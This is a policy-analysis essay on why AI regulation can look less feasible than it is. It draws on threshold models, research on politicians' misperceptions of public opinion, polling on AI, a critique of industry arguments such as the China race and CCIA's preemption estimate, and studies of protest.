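Imagine a bill that requires outside audits of frontier AI models. (All the numbers here are invented.) If its likely sponsors make a serious attempt, it has a 0.4 chance of becoming law. The sponsors know this, and the chance that they try is 0.8. The chance of enactment is the product of the two:

0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

Then a rumor spreads that the leadership will never schedule a vote. The rumor is false, but the chance that the sponsors try falls to 0.2, and the chance of enactment becomes

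0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

The bill is now a quarter as likely to pass, although only its perceived feasibility has changed. Its actual feasibility, the chance that it passes if people try to pass it, is still 0.4.

Whether a rumor does this much damage depends on how close the sponsors already were to giving up. Suppose a sponsor tries only if she thinks the chance of success exceeds a threshold, equal to what she would give up by trying divided by what success is worth to her. If her threshold is 0.3, she tries when she believes the chance is 0.4 and gives up when she believes it is 0.2. A colleague with a threshold of 0.1 tries in both cases. The rumor matters most when many sponsors are like the first one.

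The mistake is also hard to detect afterwards. The bill fails 68% of the time when the sponsors are confident and 92% of the time when they are discouraged, so observers can learn little from a single failure about whether the rumor was true or what harm it did. Sponsors who never try may even take the bill's failure as proof that the rumor was true.

### Waiting for others to go first

The example treats the sponsors as a unit, but some legislators will back a controversial bill only after enough of their colleagues have. Granovetter (1978) modeled situations of this kind in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before he does, which is the point at which the benefits he sees in joining begin to exceed the costs. Two people can therefore have the same threshold for different reasons.

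Granovetter imagines a hundred people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, then the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all hundred are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, yet newspapers would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. Granovetter concludes that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

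The general version is short. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is at most *x*, and *r*(*t*) the share who have joined by time *t*. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)],

and the process stops where *F*(*r*) = *r*. The fragility doesn't depend on the tidy sequence from 0 to 99. If the thresholds of a hundred people follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25, the equation gives about 4 rioters when the standard deviation is 12, and nearly a hundred when it is 13.

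Declaring public support for a bill is the equivalent of joining the riot. In a chamber of a hundred members whose thresholds run from 0 to 99, everyone ends up backing the bill. If the member with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the bill would have only one sponsor. Observers would call it infeasible, although one more early supporter would have brought in the whole chamber. A bill needs only a majority, so it passes if the sequence stops at 70 supporters but fails if it stops at 30.

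Legislators have ways around this problem that a crowd lacks. They can tell colleagues in private what they would do, and thirty of them can introduce a bill on the same day so that nobody has to go second. Party leaders can also block a vote whatever the thresholds are. Legislatures are therefore probably less sensitive to one person than Granovetter's crowd is. The model fits best when even admitting to conditional support is risky, for example because a member fears a well-funded opponent at the next election. A campaign could then help by making early support safer, even if it changed nobody's opinion of the bill.

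### Hidden support

The threshold model takes preferences as given and doesn't account for people misstating them. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran developed the idea of "preference falsification", which means publicly misstating what one wants because of social pressure. In his account of the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, opponents of the communist governments had hidden their views so well that they underestimated each other's numbers. Once some people spoke up, governments that had looked secure fell within weeks.

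When many people misrepresent their views, they can produce pluralistic ignorance, in which most people hold a view and wrongly believe that most others do not. This can also arise without lying, if people don't discuss the subject. A legislature would be in this state over an AI bill if most members privately favored it and each assumed that the rest were opposed. One sign would be that the bill could pass in a secret ballot but not in an open one.

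Climate policy provides a well-measured example from the general public. Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?*, analyze an earlier survey of 6,119 Americans by Sparkman and colleagues. Actual support for a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies was 67%, but respondents' average guess was 37%. Both supporters and opponents underestimated it.

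Landgren and colleagues tested whether homophily, the tendency to mix with people who agree with you, could explain why people underestimate support for climate policy. In their models, people estimate national opinion from their own views and those of their contacts. Opponents who mostly know other opponents underestimate support. Supporters who mostly know other supporters should overestimate it, but real supporters don't. Homophily alone could produce the survey's results only if supporters associated disproportionately with opponents, which Landgren and colleagues consider unrealistic. The models do match the survey if news coverage gives too much room to critics of climate policy, but the evidence for such a slant is mixed. So nobody is sure why the error exists, which makes it harder to know how to correct it.

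### How politicians misjudge their voters

Politicians make similar mistakes, and theirs affect legislation more directly. In *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2017) surveyed 3,765 American politicians in 2012 and 2014 and collected 11,803 estimates of opinion in their districts on nine issues. The main survey, in October 2014, asked state legislators and candidates for their seats what percentage of people in their district would agree with certain statements. Broockman and Skovron had taken these statements almost word for word from a national survey of 56,200 people, so they could compare the estimates with what people in those districts actually thought.

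| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% | −36 |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% | −18 |
| Abortion always legal | 55% | 46% | −9 |
| Legal status for some illegal immigrants | 46% | 37% | −9 |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% | −7 |
| Police may question suspected illegal immigrants | 38% | 50% | +12 |
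| Religious exemptions from covering birth control | 44% | 47% | +4 |

The first five policies in the table are liberal and the last two conservative, so politicians overestimated their constituents' conservatism on every policy. They knew which districts were more liberal than others, but their estimates were too conservative throughout. Both parties made the error, though Republicans accounted for much of it. Sitting members also made it, as did politicians in very competitive districts. Comparing the estimates with the opinions of voters instead of all residents made little difference.

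Caution might explain the estimates for background checks and police questioning, since people who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess near 50%. It doesn't explain why politicians put support for an assault rifle ban well below half when the true figure was above half, or why their estimate for legal status was further from 50% than the true figure.

Broockman and Skovron suggest that the bias comes from who contacts politicians. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their US House member's office to express an opinion. They were also especially likely to contact fellow Republicans, which would help explain why Republican politicians made the larger errors. In earlier decades, when the parties' supporters took part more equally, politicians don't seem to have made the same one-sided mistake. This evidence is only suggestive,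 but it implies that the bias can change. Broockman and Skovron say that protest against President Trump could shrink or even reverse it.

The contact explanation does not fit as well outside the United States. Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023) interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland for *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative* and found a conservative bias in all four countries. But according to the researchers' summary in Jotup's *Politicians believe voters to be more conservative than they really are*, right-wing citizens there were no more politically active than left-wing ones. Either the bias has different causes in different countries, or unequal contact is not the main cause anywhere.

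Congressional staff misjudge public opinion too. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports an August 2016 survey of chiefs of staff and legislative directors, which received 101 replies from 91 offices. Of these aides, 91% underestimated their constituents' support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law, while nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. This looks more like aides attributing their own opinions to their constituents than like a general conservative bias.

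A more recent study of political elites also supports the idea that people project their own opinions onto others. Alex Furnas discussed the study in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, and the interviewer summarized it as giving less support to the idea of a conservative bias. The distinction matters for AI because projection would lead supporters of regulation to overestimate their voters' support for it and opponents to underestimate it.

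Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also found that aides who had more contact with business and conservative groups, relative to liberal and citizen groups, made larger errors. This is a correlation, but an experiment in the survey had a consistent result. Aides were more likely to treat a letter as representative of their constituents if it came from a business than if it came from ordinary constituents. In later interviews, aides explained that their offices log calls, letters and emails in a database and count how many people favor or oppose a bill. Even an accurate count of these messages can badly misrepresent opinion in the district.

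These studies have limits. Fewer than one in ten of the congressional aides replied to the survey, and about one in five of the state politicians replied in 2014. A legislator may also care less about how many constituents agree with a statement than about how many would vote on the issue. If opponents of background checks are few but far more likely than supporters to vote on that basis, she can misjudge public support and still judge her electoral risk correctly. The studies show that politicians often hold false beliefs of the kind that could make a measure fail, but neither measured whether a wrong estimate led anyone to abandon a bill, so they don't show how often this happens.

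### Whether better information helps

If politicians' wrong estimates of public opinion hold bills back, sending them accurate polls may not correct those estimates. When Broockman and Skovron asked some candidates the same questions again after the November 2012 election, the candidates' estimates were no more accurate, even among those who had spent more time talking to voters. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2021) report two field experiments that offered 2,346 sitting legislators data on their constituents' opinions. According to *Beyond the Dashboard*, a data catalog's summary of the trial, legislators continued to misjudge public opinion despite their access to the data.

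Other experiments have had more success. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents, or a single poll of the district, changed how legislators voted. Druckman, Kang and colleagues found the effect described in their paper's title, *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices*, but the belief they corrected was about the other party's supporters, not about whether a bill could pass.

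These findings are compatible if legislators can ignore figures on public opinion more easily than phone calls. A call conveys an opinion, but it also shows that the caller cares enough to complain, and perhaps to remember the issue at the next election. If so, the calls may have worked by making the issue more salient, without correcting legislators' mistaken estimates of public opinion. This gives advocates of AI legislation a reason to doubt that another favorable poll will do much by itself.

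### What the public and officials say about AI

Americans tell pollsters that they want more regulation of AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, found that 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% said it had done too much. Majorities of Republicans (53%), independents (72%) and Democrats (77%) said it had done too little. Even among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% gave that answer.

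It is easy to favor more regulation when a question mentions no drawback. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) instead asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between paired hypothetical proposals. These varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often, a gap about four times as large as for either other feature. The preference for safety was clear in the United States but fell short of statistical significance in China. Respondents in neither country preferred international rules to national ones.

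Lundgren and Tallberg also found that respondents with high incomes, high education and managerial or professional jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than other respondents. Legislators tend to come from this group and spend time with it. If they judge public opinion by the people they know, they will somewhat underestimate the demand for safety rules.

Officials' views seem broadly similar to the public's, at least in surveys from the early 2020s. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Agreement that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Just over half the officials said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, which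 would give them a reason to defer to someone who sounds certain that a rule won't work.

State legislators have more power over AI companies than local officials do, but the evidence on them is thinner. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received 129 responses, from 44 states. They combined this survey with case studies of laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, and found broad support in both parties, even for some fairly controversial regulation. They attribute this partly to AI having no settled partisan sides yet, which let sponsors attach it to whichever policy area offered the least resistance. Agreement became harder once lobbying was better coordinated and bills proposed stronger tools. The survey had a response rate of about 2% and predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what state legislators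 think now.

Both surveys asked officials for their own views. Their private support for regulation doesn't show that they misjudge what other people think, which pluralistic ignorance also requires. A direct test would be to ask legislators what share of their constituents, and of their colleagues, favors a particular AI measure, and compare the answers with the actual figures. The explanations for misjudgments on other issues predict different results. If legislators guess near 50% when unsure, or hear mainly from companies that oppose regulation, they will underestimate public support. If they assume others share their opinions, those who favor regulation will tend to overestimate it.

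Such a test would also need to refer to specific measures. Someone who says the government has done too little may be thinking of fake videos or her children's homework, and have no opinion about licensing frontier models. A legislator could therefore know that most of her voters want more regulation and correctly believe that few of them are asking for a particular bill.

### When the pessimists are right

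Challenging the belief that a measure will fail helps only if the belief is wrong. If an AI bill required something logically impossible, it would have no chance of success however many legislators tried. Strong and sincere opposition has almost the same effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a licensing bill has a 0.02 chance of success if its sponsors try. Raising the chance that they try from 0.2 to 0.8 quadruples the chance of enactment, from 0.004 to 0.016, but the sponsors would probably still do better to spend the year on something else. If 60 of 100 members oppose the bill on its merits and would not back it whatever their colleagues did, it can have at most 40 supporters.

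Accurate information can also discourage people. A correct poll would have been bad news for the Democratic aides who underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act. Campaigners for AI rules who assume that most legislators secretly agree with them might also find less support than they expected.

Between countries, a lot depends on whether governments merely distrust each other or would prefer to race anyway. Suppose that each of two governments gets a payoff of 3 if both restrain their AI companies, 2 if it races while the other holds back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. If *q* is the probability it gives to the other's restraint, it should hold back when

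3*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*),

which means when *q* is greater than one half. Two governments that each expect the other to race will then do so, although both would rather not, and credible reassurance could stop them. But if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 2, as in the earlier example of repeated rounds, a government would race in a single round even if it trusted its rival completely.

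## Does industry framing make AI rules look less feasible?

A government's expectations of other governments depend partly on who advises it. American technology companies and their trade associations have warned for years that strict rules at home would let China take the lead in AI. They give other reasons why a rule could not work, whatever its merits. They repeatedly make four arguments, each about a different constraint.

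| Argument | Constraint it asserts | Measures it threatens most |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals will win the race | Other governments will not hold back | Pauses and licensing |
| State laws form a patchwork | Companies cannot follow many different rules at once | Any state law |
| Compliance costs too much | Companies cannot afford the rule, or the economy would lose too much | Audits and licensing |
| AI is inevitable or uncontrollable | Nobody can stop or steer its development | Pauses and bans |

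Only the fourth is close to a claim of a hard constraint. The others concern soft constraints, so it matters how large the obstacle is and whether anyone can reduce it.

### The race with China

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon used these fears to argue against regulation, as Mark Zuckerberg did when he testified to the Senate in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. According to AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, people also cited the race when opposing a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and an AI accountability bill.

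AI Now is a critic of the industry, but the companies' own documents also describe a race with China. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Politicians of both parties describe the same race. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China through innovation and not burden developers with European-style rules, and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, who warned that a country behind on AI would fall behind everywhere. Schumer's warning is a reason to care about the race, but it doesn't by itself justify opposing any particular rule.

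In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters think each month gained by moving faster does more for national security than any risk reduction from oversight could. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that countries are racing. He argues that the policy makes sense only if a lead gained through speed lasts, regulation slows innovation a lot, and racing without safeguards makes a country safer. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

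He disputes the first assumption, citing figures in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that fast, a country gains only a brief advantage by dropping its safeguards. But supporters of racing could draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures, since a country with a narrow lead has less time to spare. The assumption also looks stronger to people who expect AI systems to take over AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", according to which the first country to automate this research would pull away from the rest and could then disarm them. The paper quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a prominent critic of the race narrative, conceding that such a lead might at some point become permanent.

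Abiri acknowledges that his evidence on the second assumption comes largely from environmental regulation. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. This is only weak evidence about frontier AI, where companies compete over months.

How much a delay matters also depends on what it delays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies are 26 weeks ahead of Chinese ones and release three generations of models a year. A testing rule that holds back each finished model for two weeks, while work on the next one continues, cuts the lead to 24 weeks and leaves it there. If the rule instead stops all work for two weeks per generation, the lead shrinks by six weeks a year and is gone in a little over four years, assuming that China never slows down. A single 26-week pause eliminates the whole lead. The race argument is therefore strong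 against a long unilateral pause but very weak against a reporting rule. Yet in 2025, supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws used the argument against almost all state regulation of AI.

The third assumption is hard to judge in general. Abiri argues that without checks on dangerous models, capabilities useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons will reach adversaries sooner. That is a good argument for security requirements and testing models for those capabilities, but it doesn't show that every AI rule improves security.

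Abiri also argues that competitive thinking limits what governments attempt at home and reduces international agreements to "toothless declarations of principle". Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), questioning whether China is racing to build superintelligence at all and warning that acting as if it were could start the race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also think China does not yet appear bent on building superintelligence first, and that the United States should avoid provoking China. If China's leaders, like the two distrustful governments in the earlier example, would rather not race, convincing Washington that they will may be enough to make both countries race.

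The usual reply is that the competition is real. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* describes China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which speeds technologies with both civilian and military uses to its armed forces. Even The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticizes zero-sum thinking in Washington, accepts that American and Chinese companies are far ahead of everyone else. He and Heeks's (2025) literature review, *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, found that state actors and policy pundits largely drive the "AI Cold War" framing because they see AI as key to national security, so the companies did not invent the rivalry by themselves.

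This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the race is merely a lobbying device. But the competition can be real without having the form that the argument against regulation needs. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* disputes the picture of a contest with one finish line and one victor. An essay on the website of the New York State Senate, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*, points out that China has more national AI regulation than the United States and has still been catching up. (Many Chinese rules concern content, so they are a poor guide to how much safety testing would slow a company down.)

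### What Americans make of the race

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) gives politicians some reason to doubt that voters who want to beat China will oppose shared control of AI. The paper reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted in March and April 2025 and weighted to match the national population. On a ten-point scale, 72% rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. But 78% also gave monitoring and overseeing the most capable systems a 6 or higher, and 48% gave it a 10.

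The survey then asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. Among those who chose a definite option, more than half picked a multinational partnership or a public-private one. Many people had no settled view, since "none of the above" was the most common single answer.

Sargent and colleagues also estimated how each attitude relates to this choice, holding the other attitudes, age, income and sex constant. With each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership, the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" were about 14% higher, and the odds of choosing private firms were about 11% higher. The odds of choosing a multinational partnership did not clearly change with this concern, but they were about 23% higher with each extra point on the importance of monitoring. Concern about Chinese leadership is thus associated with a preference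 for American institutions, though the public as a whole can be concerned and still be open to sharing control.

The survey did not randomly assign some respondents to hear the race argument, so it did not test the argument itself. It also asked who should operate AI systems, not who should write the rules. When Lundgren and Tallberg asked about rules, Americans did not prefer international ones to national ones. The respondents were members of the public, so the results don't show what legislators think could pass.

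### A patchwork of state laws

Supporters of federal preemption often argue that companies cannot follow fifty different sets of AI rules. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, found many examples of this argument in comments to the White House on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of "a patchwork of regulations that risks bogging down innovation". The General Catalyst Institute, linked to a venture capital firm, said that fragmented rules would be especially hard on startups. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, complained that many states had acted on their own. Americans for Prosperity's *Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) linked this argument to the AI race, telling Congress that fragmentation threatened national security.

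The complaint has some merit. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, among others. Each company has to work out which of these laws apply to it. But CCIA doesn't separate the laws that bind AI developers from the rest in its count, or identify any two that a company could not obey at the same time.

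Different state rules are less of a problem than conflicting ones. If one state requires a report within fifteen days of an incident and another requires it within three, a company can satisfy both by reporting within three. Complying with both would be impossible only if one state required a disclosure that the other prohibited. Differences still make compliance more expensive, which is harder on small companies because they have less money.

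A strict federal law would end the patchwork of state laws just as well as a lax one, so the patchwork is also no argument for weak rules. The essay on the New York State Senate's website objects that Congress was not offering a coherent federal law, and that the realistic alternative to state laws was almost no lasting federal law on AI. In that case, preemption would remove the differences between state laws but leave few rules in place.

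States have often regulated AI despite the argument. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) notes that California and New York enacted AI laws while federal policy moved the other way, primarily in the name of beating China. In 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, SB 5, because it "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that he signed it anyway.

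### Compliance costs and the $600 billion estimate

Venture capital firms make the cost argument most bluntly. True Ventures, quoted by Carvão and colleagues, called compulsory assessments of algorithms' effects a "gut punch to startups". The New York essay replies that compliance costs are trivial for trillion-dollar companies, and that opponents of state laws don't estimate them. Both sides could be right, because a fixed cost that Google would hardly notice might ruin a company of ten people. Legislators can deal with this by exempting small developers. For example, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, covers only developers who train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

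CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) argues that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, a figure that S&P Global (2025) and CFO Dive both reported. This is an estimate of the benefits of preemption, not of what any particular law costs.

The smaller part is $39 billion from cheaper procurement. CCIA expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. It takes a figure from its own research that workers using AI are 15% more productive, assumes that uniform rules would increase adoption by 20%, and multiplies:

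0.15 × 0.20 × $1.3 trillion = $39 billion.

CCIA gives no source for the 20%. Its calculation works only if preemption adds new AI users equal to a fifth of the whole workforce and contractors pass on the entire gain in lower prices. If half the workers would use AI anyway, and preemption raised their number by 20%, the new users would be a tenth of the workforce and the saving would halve.

The other $561 billion is additional tax revenue. Here CCIA starts from a forecast by Penn Wharton that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035. For each year, it compares GDP under preemption with a baseline from the Congressional Budget Office, and multiplies the difference by 17.3%, the share of GDP that the federal government usually collects. For 2035, the two GDP figures are $44,595 billion and $43,936 billion, and

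44,595 / 43,936 = 1.015.

CCIA thus attributes Penn Wharton's entire forecast gain from AI to preemption. The estimate assumes that without preemption, AI would add nothing to GDP beyond the baseline for ten years. CCIA's text makes a weaker claim, that state laws would push "most" of the benefits outside that period, but gives no evidence for that either. Its own productivity figure suggests that workers were already benefiting from AI in a year when states enacted 131 AI laws.

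A better calculation would include *s*, the share of AI's contribution to GDP that depends on preemption:

extra revenue = *s* × $561 billion.

CCIA sets *s* at 1. If preemption instead raised adoption by 20%, as in the procurement calculation, and the gain were proportional to adoption, *s* would be 0.2/1.2, or one sixth, and the revenue would be about $94 billion. This estimate still relies on the unsupported 20%, and if state laws barely affect adoption, *s* is close to zero. CCIA also leaves out any benefits of the laws that preemption would remove, such as harm they might prevent.

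Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the savings at up to $269 billion. For the later estimate, CCIA reduced the assumed productivity gain from 25% to 15%, which cut the procurement saving from $65 billion to $39 billion. But projected revenue rose from $204 billion to $561 billion, mainly because CCIA now assumed the extra GDP would grow every year instead of staying at $120 billion. Neither version measured the effect of any state law. The $600 billion is better understood as a guess at what AI might add to federal finances, almost all of which could come with or without preemption.

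### Inevitability

In a May 2023 post, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI argued that it would be very difficult to stop people from creating superintelligence because the benefits are so large, the cost falls each year and more groups are trying to build it. They thought that even a global surveillance regime might fail to prevent it. But they also called for an international agency that could inspect the most advanced projects, so they were using inevitability to argue against halting development, not against regulation in general.

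The claim that advanced AI is inevitable is partly true. Nobody can make researchers forget how to train a model, or reliably recall a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) once a company has published them. These limits are close to hard constraints. But training a frontier model takes more specialized chips and electricity than most organizations can obtain, which gives governments some influence over who trains one and when. Even if a technology is inevitable in the long run, a law can delay it by ten years and ensure that inspectors are in place when it arrives.

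Belief in inevitability could also help make itself true. *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology* (Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, 2021) draws on earlier research which found that as more people share an expectation about a technology, they gradually turn it into requirements and guidelines. The paper analyzes 49 AI policy documents published from 2016 to 2018 by governments, international bodies, think tanks and others in the EU and the United States. Although the documents appeared amid hype about fast progress, they gave the state an active role in both promoting AI and reducing its risks. So expecting rapid change did not lead the people who wrote them to conclude that governments were powerless.

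### Evidence of influence

The industry's use of these arguments is easy to document. It is harder to find out whether they change what officials think is feasible.

Carvão and colleagues studied all 10,068 published comments on the AI Action Plan. They read 45 closely and used a language model to sort the rest by type of sender and outlook. A second model assigned the same label for about 99% of the senders and 85% of the outlooks. After they removed 485 comments as off-topic or too vague, 16 remained from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from what they called civil society. The companies mostly wanted light regulation and federal preemption, while civil society put more emphasis on accountability and preventing harm.

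"Civil society" is an awkward category here because it includes trade associations and banks along with individuals and charities. The filtering also removed a comment that called AI a "huckster scam", even though it made clear what its author would support. A bigger problem for judging influence is that the comments show only what people asked for. In January 2025, before the White House invited comments, the president had already ordered officials to remove barriers to American AI leadership. If the final plan resembles what the industry wanted, the companies may have persuaded the government, or the two may have agreed from the start.

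For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture, in which policy comes to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. The experts mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management in 9. Their main worry was that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that favored some goals too heavily. Agenda-setting and information management are the channels most likely to affect perceived feasibility, since they determine which options officials hear about and what they hear about them. But these counts don't measure how often companies succeed through each channel or whether officials' beliefs changed.

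A field experiment by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who also worked on the survey of state legislators described earlier, comes closer to showing cause and effect. In 2021, they worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislators about AI policy. They randomly varied whether the email offered a story or expert information, and whether it presented AI as an ethical and social issue or as one of economic and strategic competition. They then measured engagement, such as clicks on links. Stories engaged legislators about as well as expert information did, and the competition frame had no clear advantage over the ethical one.

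The result is mild evidence against the idea that legislators are strongly drawn to talk of competition. However, the experiment predates ChatGPT, and the messages came from a think tank rather than a company with money to spend. Clicks also measure interest, not beliefs about a bill's chances, so an office could read every message it receives about China and still expect an audit law to pass and work.

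The effect of these arguments is also hard to separate from the power of the people who make them. Companies used several of them against California's SB 1047 in 2024, and they also fund election campaigns. A legislator who drops a bill and cites the race with China may believe what she says, or she may fear the next election and want a more respectable reason.

### Divided companies, and other people's impossibilities

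The industry is divided on AI rules. Carvão and colleagues found that OpenAI, Meta and the venture capital firms emphasized speed most. Microsoft and IBM favored rules that vary with risk, although IBM preferred voluntary impact assessments to compulsory outside audits. Anthropic wanted the government to require tests of frontier models if there was evidence that they posed critical national security risks.

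Anthropic also cited the AI race when it argued for strict limits on chip exports and better security at AI companies. It warned that the theft of one frontier model could "collapse the export control regime". Framing AI as a race can therefore make security rules look urgent and practical, even though it makes a pause look impossible.

Some people distrust companies that ask for regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that hasty rules may end up serving the dominant companies that lawmakers consult about AI. On this view, a large laboratory might support licensing because it expects smaller competitors to struggle to comply. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that explanation because large technology companies have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones to keep rivals out. It adds that AI also threatens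 other organized groups, such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, any of which could try to use an AI regulator to protect itself. A company's support for a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule is good, but it undermines another company's claim that nobody could comply with it.

Advocates of strict rules make claims about impossibility too. Amadori and colleagues describe an "extinction doctrine", according to which humanity could not keep or regain control of a superintelligent system whose goals were incompatible with human goals. Anyone sure that developers won't learn to prevent this in time will think licensing superintelligence is infeasible, because no regulator could honestly certify it as safe, and will think only a ban would work. Abiri writes that deregulation "guarantees" the deployment of systems nobody can control. These claims about technical feasibility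 need as much evidence as a company's claim that an audit is unworkable.

Officials have more power than either group to make their predictions come true. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. When officials who can block a rule give such warnings, they are partly describing their own choice, like a senator who calls a bill infeasible because he opposes it.

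## What do studies of protest and radical demands show?

Companies and officials can tell a legislator directly that an AI rule won't work. People outside government and industry usually have to get her attention first, and they may change her mind about the issue without changing whether she thinks a bill can pass. Public contestation could affect what she expects to pass in at least five ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

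| Route | What happens | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Politicians learn that more people want a measure than they had thought | Their estimates of public support become more accurate after a campaign |
| Salience | People give the issue more weight when they vote | More voters switch sides over the issue, and politicians expect them to |
| Framing | Protesters supply a new way of seeing the issue | Journalists and legislators adopt the protesters' terms and discuss the options that go with them |
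| Contrast | A radical demand makes a moderate one look reasonable | Officials think the same moderate bill is more realistic after hearing the radical demand |
| Cost of inaction | Ignoring the issue becomes more trouble than acting on it | Legislators act even though their opinion of the measure hasn't changed |

When an issue gets more public attention and inaction has worse consequences, a bill becomes more feasible whether or not politicians notice, whereas information corrects mistaken beliefs about the obstacles it faces. Researchers have mostly measured votes, news coverage and public attitudes, and have rarely asked politicians which bills they expect to pass.

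### Rain as a natural experiment

The effects of protest are hard to measure because people protest where they already care. A county with a large rally might have voted the protesters' way without one. Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used the weather to avoid this problem. The Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States on April 15, 2009. Rain kept people at home in some counties. After the researchers accounted for how often it rains in each county, that day's weather was nearly unrelated to local politics.

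They could therefore compare dry counties with rainy ones:

effect per protester = (votes in dry counties − votes in rainy counties) / (protesters in dry counties − protesters in rainy counties).

Madestam and colleagues compared counties where it rained on the day of the Tea Party rallies with similar counties that stayed dry. They divided the difference in Republican votes at the 2010 midterm elections by the difference in protesters, and estimated that each protester accounted for roughly 7 to 14 votes. Most of those voters can't have been at the rallies, so the rallies must have influenced people who didn't attend. The movement was also stronger afterwards in places that had stayed dry, and members of Congress voted more conservatively if their districts had held larger rallies.

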